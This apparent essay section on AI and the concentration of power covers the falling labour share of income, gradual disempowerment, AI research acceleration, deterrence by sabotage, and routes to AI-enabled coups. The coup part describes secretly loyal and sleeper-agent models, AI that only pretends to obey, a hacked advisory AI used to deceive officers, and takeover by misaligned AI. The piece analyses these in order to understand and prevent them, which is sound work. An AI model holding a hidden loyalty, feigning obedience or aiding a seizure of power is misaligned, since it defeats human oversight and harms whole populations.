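In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the United States. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. The share was 49.5 per cent in 1929, the first year in the official series, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits, meanwhile, have reached a record share.

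The share has fallen by 1.8 percentage points in a year. The previous fall of 6.6 points, from 58 per cent in 1980 to 51.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, took 45 years, according to Fortune (2026). But one year is a short period, and the government often revises these estimates.

A different official measure of labour's share is also at a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve said in November that this share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

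The decline in labour's share began two decades before ChatGPT. GDN Online attributes it to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation. Scheid (2026) attributes part of the recent fall to AI, which is plausible. But the Star-Telegram reports that one of the economists behind a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study said labour's share seems to be falling in all industries. If AI were the main cause, the fall should be concentrated in the industries that use it most.

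In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, an article for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Long (2026) argues that shareholders have gained less than people suppose. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68 per cent, while dividends and interest grew by only 52 per cent. Income from housing, much of it the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, grew by 92 per cent, and taxes on production and imports grew by 87 per cent. After-tax profits grew by 113 per cent, but companies kept most of the increase to reinvest.

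Long is right that some of the income workers lost went to homeowners and the government. Her point about reinvested profits is much weaker, because those profits still belong to the shareholders. A company that spends them on data centres instead of paying dividends usually makes its shares more valuable, and half the country owns almost none of those shares.

Spending on AI hardware is growing faster than any of these figures. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about four times what they were spending when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. It projects $770 billion for the whole year and over $1 trillion for 2027. Much of the money goes to the chip designer Nvidia, whose yearly revenue rose from $27 billion to more than $200 billion in the three years to January 2026.

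Computing power is also concentrated in a few countries. In 2025 Epoch estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15 per cent. Its data covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, so the true shares could be rather different.

None of these numbers shows that the owners of compute will earn a large share of national income. Capital spending is a cost, and some of it has nothing to do with AI. If customers don't pay enough for AI, the cloud companies' shareholders will lose money. But even a crash might leave fewer owners. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) compares the situation to the railway busts and warns that dominant firms could absorb failing rivals.

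### Four futures for the AI market

Who profits from AI depends partly on how the market develops. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures, which differ in how interchangeable AI models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, writes mainly about Europe, but most of the analysis applies elsewhere.

| Future | Models | Cost of competing | Who gains most |
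|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Interchangeable | Low | Companies that build applications or control the route to customers |
| Brent Crude AI | Interchangeable | High | Owners of infrastructure, with openings for application builders |
| Specialized Frontiers | Distinct | Low | Companies with their own data and expertise in a particular industry |
| Big AI | Distinct | High | The leading AI developers and large technology companies |

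In the Generic AI future, many companies can make AI, as with a medicine whose patent has expired. In the Brent Crude future, named after a type of oil, one company's product is as good as another's, but only very large companies can afford to produce it. Companies that supply chips and compute benefit in all four futures. Only the Big AI future would justify investors' current valuations of the leading AI developers.

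The market in late 2026 seems to lie between Brent Crude AI and Big AI. Competing at the frontier costs billions, which rules out the two futures in which general-purpose models are cheap to build. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so customers with ordinary tasks can switch fairly easily, but those who need the strongest model have few suppliers to choose from.

Many economists would reply that competition passes most of the gains to users whichever companies win. Trammell and Patel themselves note that most of the growth from railways went to people who could now move goods cheaply, and little to the railways' owners. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations. The rapid fall in AI prices suggests that users are again getting much of the benefit.

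This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a few AI developers will inevitably own the economy. It is less comforting for workers, because the users who gain include employers who have replaced their staff. In the insurance example, fierce competition between AI providers would cut the insurer's AI bill from $5 million to perhaps $1 million, but the clerks would still have no jobs. If insurers also competed fiercely, the clerks would benefit from cheaper insurance. But someone whose income falls from $50,000 to $10,000 can buy as much as before only if prices fall by 80 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues warn that land, energy and raw materials could instead become more expensive, because AI companies would want them too.

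Concentrated ownership in one market does not necessarily lead to great inequality. Trammell and Patel mention that two firms produce 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, which hardly affects the distribution of income because people spend so little on carrots. Concentrated ownership of AI matters more as AI does a larger share of all work.

### The intelligence curse

People without income can still vote, and governments could tax the owners and share out the money. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would stay willing to do this. They define the intelligence curse as what happens when powerful actors can get what they need from AI and so lose their incentive to invest in people, which can happen without anyone planning a coup.

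Most governments depend on taxing workers, so they gain when citizens are healthy, educated and free to start businesses. Companies treat skilled employees well for a similar reason. If AI did the work, governments would get their revenue from AI companies and their customers, and spending on schools would bring them no return. Some people say parents will always want human teachers, but Drago and Laine reply that somebody must also be willing and able to pay them.

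Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse government and more poverty than countries with varied economies. Taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They suggest watching for the share from company taxes to rise towards those levels.

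Oil states have fared very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Equatorial Guinea, which had no large oil income until the 1990s, but its president's circle has kept most of the money since then.

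The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers face. The Sultan of Oman had reason to fear a revolt, so he spent money on the population. Drago and Laine don't expect fear of revolt to protect people from the intelligence curse, because AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolts hopeless.

Norway is the most encouraging case. It was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies mostly avoided this. But Norway still needed its people as workers, soldiers and officials, and a fully automated state would not, so Norway's record may understate the risk that automation poses to strong democracies.

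### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument beyond taxes. They define gradual disempowerment as AI replacing people in one role after another until humans can no longer influence the systems they depend on. This can happen without any AI rebelling, even if each one does exactly what its user asked.

People influence society deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because society needs them. A government depends on soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and on officials, who might leak or delay a cruel order. A harmful ideology usually needs living followers, so one that destroys its followers tends to die out. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could remove these limits, because machines can do the policing and paperwork and can keep spreading an idea even if it harms people.

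Competition pushes companies to let AI make decisions without human checks. Suppose one company's managers check every decision its AI makes, while a rival lets its AI decide and responds ten times faster. The cautious company loses customers until it copies its rival or closes. Governments face similar pressure from other governments. A manager or minister may dislike handing decisions to AI and still have good reasons to do it.

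In relative disempowerment, the milder outcome, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but their share of influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they can't reliably get food, land or energy because richer and more productive AI-run organisations outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction. The step from relative disempowerment to extinction is the most speculative part of their argument, because governments would have to let AI-run organisations outbid starving voters.

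Researchers also disagree about who would end up with power. Drago and Laine expect it to stay with a few human owners, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners may lose it too, because AI systems will make decisions too fast and in too much detail for anyone to supervise. A shareholder who owns half the economy but can't understand or overrule the AI systems that run it has much less power than that share of wealth would normally bring.

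### Voting, redistribution and slow adoption

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start businesses, and this reason disappears when machines do both. Voters also resent inherited wealth more than high wages. In the numerical example, even without growth, a government could keep the poorer half at $51,000 by taking roughly $2 million of the richest ten people's $8.5 million. Restoring the next 40 people's old income would take about $1.4 million more, which the same ten could still pay.

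Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution would make everyone dependent on the state. Paying taxes gives citizens some economic leverage over their government, and that leverage would be reversed if they lived on government payments instead. Redistribution would solve the economic problem, but people would rely more heavily on elections to protect their income just as governments were losing their practical reasons to respect voters. This is a serious worry, though pensioners in many democracies live mainly on public money and are still among the voters politicians try hardest to please. But pensioners have working relatives and fellow citizens who expect to retire, so their position is more secure than that of a whole population without work.

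Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep power through their ability to cause damage, even if nobody needs their labour. The commenter who predicted that AI systems would own the capital calls this unconvincing. A homemade virus harms people far more than it harms a state that runs on machines, and a government that feared its citizens' weapons would have a reason to want fewer citizens. Spreading destructive power would also bring back all the dangers of having many people hold it.

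The owners can also move their investments abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax on capital. If the investor earns 5 per cent a year and puts all the earnings in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the first in about a decade. If automation raised returns to 100 per cent a year, this would take less than a year. Any scheme for sharing the wealth would therefore work much better if many countries adopted it together.

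All of this may take a long time. Drago and Laine say companies could be slowed by obstacles including regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers. They expect large firms to stop hiring junior staff first and to replace senior staff much later, and they think robots will lag behind software. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would be able to do all human work was just after 2100, but models were far weaker then than they are today.

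Slow adoption doesn't remove the incentives that Drago and Laine describe, but it affects whether voters can respond to them. While wages are about half of national income, governments need workers' taxes and companies need their labour, so a strike or an election can still force concessions. Voters who wait until wages are 10 per cent of national income will have much less to bargain with.

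## Whether a small lead can become lasting dominance

Voters have years to respond if people lose their bargaining power gradually, but they would have far less time if one AI developer suddenly pulled away from the others. The danger depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth and how quickly the developer could use it.

### Three kinds of lead

A company with more customers than its rivals can lose its lead to a better product, and it still has to obey the law. Military superiority gives more power but also has limits. The United States has far stronger armed forces than North Korea but can't dictate to its government, partly because North Korea has nuclear weapons.

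A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. Bostrom uses the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of military advantage that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure, but those rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Only the second level, a "strategic monopoly", would be a decisive strategic advantage, because the state could also prevent nuclear retaliation, perhaps by using AI to locate every missile submarine and mobile launcher.

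Even a brief advantage could have permanent effects. Its holder might use a few months of superiority to disable every rival's data centres, and then nobody would catch up.

### Why the same gap in months could matter more

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that a small lead could become lasting dominance even among companies that are now almost level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the leader will make much more progress in those few months. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company that is a few months ahead around the time AI matches human AI researchers would quickly build systems vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

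She describes two ways the company could then threaten a government. The police and army might need its AI to protect them from other AI, and so depend on a system that could be loyal to the company's chief executive. The company might instead keep its best AI for itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the American military.

If a measure of ability doubles every *d* months and the leader is *g* months ahead, the leader scores 2^(*g*/*d*) times as high as the follower. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task AI can complete, as METR measures it, doubles about every 3.6 months.

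| Time for ability to double | What a four-month lead is worth |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | A factor of 2.2 |
| 2 months | A factor of 4 |
| 1 month | A factor of 16 |
| Half a month | A factor of 256 |

No measured trend comes close to the last row, but the table shows how a lead that now means a somewhat better product could later mean a much larger advantage.

The follower in this example always stays four months behind, however large the factor, so it will reach the leader's present ability in four months. The leader has to use its advantage before then or find a way to hold the follower back.

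### What a doubling does not measure

Most of the tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A model that can handle tasks 256 times as long is therefore not 256 times as powerful. AI does worse at messier work, and most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. A plan to overpower a state would also need a lot of judgement. The update by Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks that require it. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

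Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's estimate of how fast AI task lengths are growing is more reliable than its estimate of the lengths themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that allowing for errors in how long the tasks take people changes the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a consistent error in those human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The gap between tests and ordinary work may be much bigger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at an 80 per cent success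 rate, extrapolations of METR's results give task lengths 33 times those that OpenAI records on its own internal work.

How much power an ability brings also depends on the obstacles to using it. An AI that finds software flaws 256 times as fast still can't reach a missile launcher that has no network connection.

### Evidence that progress is speeding up

METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speedup (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

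In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who did not work on the study, shows that doubling the pace requires far more than twice the research labour. Suppose extra compute for training and better methods each used to supply half of the progress. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must now contribute three times as much, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Finding methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally,

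research output = √(labour × experimental compute)

so tripling the output with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten by now because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. If these estimates are right, AI already helps researchers enormously, but the shortage of compute cancels much of the benefit.

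In November, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which models first learn by predicting text, and the loss measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. Pachocki hoped that companies would adopt it as a shared measure for safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

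This may be a one-off jump. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and got the benefit of two years of ordinary human research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

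Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general capability index as 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, stored-up improvements will be a much less convincing explanation.

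Reasoning models could also explain Anthropic's acceleration. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI was not yet good enough at programming to have caused that speed-up. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared. Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, so its view that AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up deserves some weight. Progress has very probably accelerated, but it is much less certain that a feedback loop is the cause.

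### The leaders are still close together

So far, faster progress has not given any developer a lasting lead. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 put it ahead for a while, but Anthropic then sped up too and overtook it. Open-weight models have also stayed within months of the best closed ones.

This is good evidence about the recent past, when a few months made about a twofold difference. It is weaker evidence about a period in which AI does nearly all the research, and it mainly covers released models.

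The important question is whether the feedback loop would keep getting faster without more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, which produces more research, which produces better AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the view that a shortage of compute makes extra labour nearly useless, since labour has already doubled the pace. But the shortage could still start to matter later, and he thinks the outcome could go either way.

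Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast. A four-month lead would then equal 8 to 12 months of progress at the old pace. A lead of that size would be very profitable but probably not decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a tenfold speed-up, which would make the same four months equal more than three years of progress at the old pace. If each advance sped up the next, the lead could be worth much more.

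### From better AI to control of the world

A large lead in AI becomes a lead in weapons only after somebody builds the weapons. Suppose the leader's AI designs a nearly perfect missile defence in a week, but building the factories and interceptors takes three years. A follower four months behind would have an equally good design long before the first interceptor was ready, and could start building its own system or look for ways to defeat the leader's. Experiments also take time, and finding out whether a part survives six months at sea may require a six-month test.

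AI could shorten these delays by running better simulations and directing robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. If that took five years, a four-month lead would be worth nearly seven years of ordinary progress. But a large lead does not automatically produce control. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first and chose not to use them against the Soviet Union, so a more ruthless government with a larger arsenal might have achieved more.

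Cyberattacks are the most likely exception, because they don't require a factory. A company or state that could break into its rivals' data centres might corrupt their training runs, extend a four-month lead to a year, and use that time to build something else. Its rivals could best protect themselves by disconnecting their most important systems, though this would slow their own work.

Rivals can also copy or steal the leader's model, though if the leader never sells its best model, spies would be the main threat. If the leader's ability doubles every half month, a stolen model would be 16 times less capable than the leader's after two months, unless the thief has enough chips to use it for research too.

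A government could also intervene, because a company's data centres and staff are on some country's territory. Officials can cut off the electricity or arrest people while the company is still designing its weapons. But they have to notice in time, which is harder if the company keeps its strongest models private, and they may hesitate if the army already depends on the company's AI. In a comment on Cotra's essay, Linch calls partial or full nationalisation of AI companies much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Nationalisation would prevent a corporate takeover, but it would give the same power to whoever runs the government.

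### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Other countries would have reasons to stop that government. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack one another because the victim would strike back. Under MAIM, a state has little reason to make a bid for dominance through AI because it can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

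Rivals would want to stop a state's superintelligence project whether or not they expected it to succeed, because they would be at the state's mercy if it controlled the superintelligence and in danger, along with everyone else, if it lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in the position MAIM describes, because sabotage is relatively easy. To make that position more stable, they recommend that states spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see what happens inside them. They consider a voluntary pause unrealistic because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it. They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, since satellites would spot it and China would not wait for it to finish.

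The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak on timing. A country that retaliates for a nuclear attack knows the attack has happened, but one that sabotages an AI project has to act beforehand, on a guess about what the AI will soon be able to do. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR says that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and foreign spies would usually know less. Better methods can also speed up progress inside an existing data centre without any change visible to satellites.

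The threat may not be believable either. The United States and China are the states most likely to lead in AI, and they are also the hardest to threaten, because bombing a data centre in either would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel and the United States did bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

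Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it may only delay a project. Developers can keep copies of a model's weights in several places and resume training from a backup. After one attack, a state would probably hide and guard its project better, making its progress harder for rivals to estimate. Fear could also lead a rival to strike early over a false alarm.

The threat of sabotage is still useful. A leader who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of losing $100 billion worth of data centres has a strong reason to reassure other countries, and the recommendations on transparency would help even if nobody carried out an attack. But MAIM protects states only from one another. A ruler who used AI only to dominate their own population might never alarm a foreign government enough to provoke sabotage.

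## How a few people could seize power with AI

People usually can't count on foreign governments to protect them from their own rulers. They have often had to rely on soldiers and officials, whom rulers need and who can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the commanders of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed on its third day.

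In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) describes how rulers who rely on other people have to choose between loyalty and competence. A general who can win wars can also stage a coup, so dictators often appoint mediocre people who depend on them, and their governments perform badly as a result. If AI could do a general's or a censor's work without trying to take the ruler's place, a dictator could have both loyalty and competence.

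Some governments are already replacing people with AI. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. The head of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, has said that some of its presenters don't exist, and was pleased that nobody can arrest them. Such presenters also can't protest, as Marina Ovsyannikova, an employee of Russian state television, did in 2022 when she walked onto a live news broadcast with an anti-war sign.

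### What counts as extreme power concentration

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for calling a concentration of power extreme. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that power must severely disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The definition excludes a company that earns a fifth of the world's income but still obeys the courts, and a dictatorship that a rival general or the dictator's death could end.

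Under extreme power concentration, AI does what it is told, but only a few people give the orders. This differs from rule by misaligned AI, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people lose control of them. Solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI to reliably do what its operators intend, would prevent rule by misaligned AI. But it could make the danger of power concentration worse, because a would-be dictator could then trust AI to follow orders.

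*New 80k problem profile*, a post by the researcher Rose Hadshar, mentions two objections to distinguishing takeovers by people using AI from takeovers by AI itself: that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so it would be hard to tell at the time who was in charge, and that most of the value of the future would be lost either way. The first objection is fair, since someone might stage a coup with AI that only pretends to obey, and later lose power to it. But the distinction still matters for prevention, because a test showing that an AI always obeys its owner would ease concerns about misalignment but not about the owner using the AI to seize power.

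### Three things that make a coup easier

The most detailed account of the problem is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. No model could do all of this when they wrote it in April 2025, though AI has since become much better at hacking and persuasion. They identify three risk factors.

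**Loyalty to one leader.** An army that replaces soldiers with robots has to decide whose orders the robots will follow. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so having the robots obey the president could seem reasonable. But people would also want them to obey the law, and the president might give an illegal order or disagree with a court about what the law is. Robots that refused every order of disputed legality would be little use in a war, but robots that took the president's word for what is legal would carry out a coup if the president ordered one. Forethought worries that a country under threat would deploy military robots before anyone had decided how they should handle such orders.

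**Secret loyalties.** A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group against its stated purpose. The AI is like a spy, except that developers can copy it millions of times. The person most likely to create a secret loyalty is the head of a leading AI company. Suppose a chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that follow orders, and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation designs the one after it, and eventually the company's AI runs weapons for the army, while the chief executive could still be the only human who knows about the loyalty.

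Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Forethought says that current versions are basic and easy to discover, and that installing one in a major model would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. The worry is that colleagues might not notice once AI does that work.

Passing a loyalty from one generation to the next also gives inspectors several chances to find it. If an audit of each generation has a 50 per cent chance of finding the loyalty, the chance that at least one of four audits finds it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. This assumes that the audits are independent, which is optimistic. Auditors who use the same method each time may keep missing the same thing, and they may rely on help from the AI they are checking.

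**Exclusive access.** Companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release those best at hacking or designing weapons. Many researchers inside these companies now need the strongest models to do their jobs, but if AI takes over the research, access may narrow to a few executives or officials. They could also demand versions without safeguards or monitoring, and employees would find it difficult to refuse.

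The risk factors reinforce one another. A president with sole use of the best AI could ask it how to get loyal machines into the army. A company head could use AI researchers to hide a loyalty in an AI system so well that outsiders couldn't find it.

### Coups with and without robot soldiers

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI.

| Route | How it works | What has to be true first |
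|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | A leader orders autonomous weapons to seize power, and they obey | The army relies on such weapons and has built them to obey one person |
| Secret loyalty | Weapons pass the army's tests but later follow their developer | The army relies on them, and no inspector finds the loyalty |
| Hacking | An attacker takes over some weapons and disables others | The army relies on them, and the attacker is far better at hacking than the defenders |
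| Secret build-up | A company or official manufactures a private force | AI can design weapons and run factories with almost no people |

The plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the fight. Hacking many different weapons at once would be more plausible if one company's AI had designed most of them and reused the same software.

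None of these routes is open yet, because no army has machines that could hold a capital city without soldiers. AI could help with older methods much sooner. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, often because the plotters made victory look certain. An officer who dislikes a coup may still not want to be the only one resisting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI for strategic advice. The plotters hack it and use it to tell all the officers at the same moment that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

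An elected leader may be able to seize power with AI without an ordinary coup. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use. Suppose a tax authority can examine one return in a hundred. With AI it could examine all of them and find small mistakes in most, and a president could then prosecute only opponents, on charges that were all true. The leader could also use AI to replace officials who might object, including those who run elections, until the leader was strong enough to dissolve the legislature without much resistance. This route requires the fewest new inventions because democracies already decay this way.

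Control of one government is still a long way from control of the world. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, also by Hadshar, discusses whether one country could simply outgrow the others. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world's output grows by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. Its output starts at a third of the rest of the world's and has to reach 99 times as much for the country to have 99 per cent of the total. That takes

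log(297) ÷ log(1.30 ÷ 1.03) ≈ 24 years

Other countries would have time to copy the technology or refuse to trade, so this is much less of a threat if the leader can't keep its methods secret. 80,000 Hours considers it possible but speculative that a leader could outgrow other countries like this.

### The 23 per cent estimate

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous researcher nonplus (2026) estimates that there is about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The post assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem.

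Heads of government play a part in more than half of this risk. The two most likely scenarios are that an autocracy gets ahead of democratic countries in AI and that the leader of a democracy allies with a top AI company. Scenarios in which company leaders act without a head of government add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it.

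The estimates come partly from gut feeling and partly from a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. Breaking a guess into smaller guesses can expose a mistake in the reasoning, but it adds no data. It can also make the result very sensitive to those smaller guesses. If a takeover requires four steps, the overall chance is about 6 per cent when each step has a 50 per cent chance, and 24 per cent when each has a 70 per cent chance. Hardly anyone can say with confidence whether a president would find it 50 or 70 per cent likely that the army would accept loyal robots. nonplus says the ranges around the estimates are wide.

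The estimate also assumes that both conditions are met. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of that should count it as about 12 percentage points of risk, then add whatever risk remains if they aren't both met. However, the threshold of 25 people excludes some outcomes that would be very bad for everyone else, such as rule by a party of 500 families that nobody could ever remove.

Other researchers are more pessimistic. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* says its writers' earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that the race between AI companies would end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. That prediction includes takeovers by misaligned AI, so it isn't directly comparable. 80,000 Hours gives no figure but calls extreme concentration of power "far from guaranteed".

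The ordering of the routes seems more trustworthy than the total. A head of government already commands an army and a police force, while a company's leaders would have to build or capture forces of their own. The large share assigned to an autocracy overtaking the democracies is more debatable. China is the obvious candidate, and its best released models are only months behind those of the United States, but it has far fewer advanced chips.

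### What stands in the way

A plot needs secrecy, and each additional plotter is another person who might leak it. The same arithmetic makes a weapon more dangerous when more people have it. If each plotter has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing the plan, the chance that at least one does is 99 per cent with 100 plotters but only 23 per cent with five. Leaks therefore protect very well against coups that need hundreds of people, but poorly against the coups that Forethought fears, in which AI does nearly all the work.

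Gunitsky, who developed his argument with the security expert Bruce Schneier, thinks that rulers who replace their officials with AI will end up depending on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain it. Rulers can't judge these engineers' work, and an engineer could delay a warning or make a recognition system fail on the day a rival marches on the capital. Gunitsky calls the engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. The Russian government seems to know how much it needs such people. When computer specialists began to flee after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription.

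Officials can also resist before anyone replaces them. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

These are good reasons to doubt that a dictator could do this with the AI of 2026. They apply less to AI that can maintain itself, though Gunitsky doesn't expect such AI in the foreseeable future. AI already does much of the programming at leading companies, so the number of engineers a dictator needs may fall quickly. A dictator who dismissed them all would still have to trust, with no engineers left to ask, that nobody had secretly made the AI loyal to someone else.

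Competition between developers also helps. If several companies have equally strong AI, one can search another's models for hidden loyalties, and none can easily hack all the others. This mainly protects people from a power grab by company leaders. But a president with authority over all the companies in a country might be able to use all their models.

Government power over companies has the same drawback. 80,000 Hours warns that stricter oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so. If the figures from nonplus are roughly right, a takeover by officials is already the greater danger, so moving control from companies to a head of government could increase the total risk. Oversight by legislatures and courts partly avoids this problem, because they can check the government too.

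Finally, a plotter may be afraid of the AI, since giving it an army would be a huge gamble for anyone who isn't sure that the alignment problem has been solved. But this fear is least likely to stop reckless people, who do sometimes seize power.

### When wide access helps the plotters

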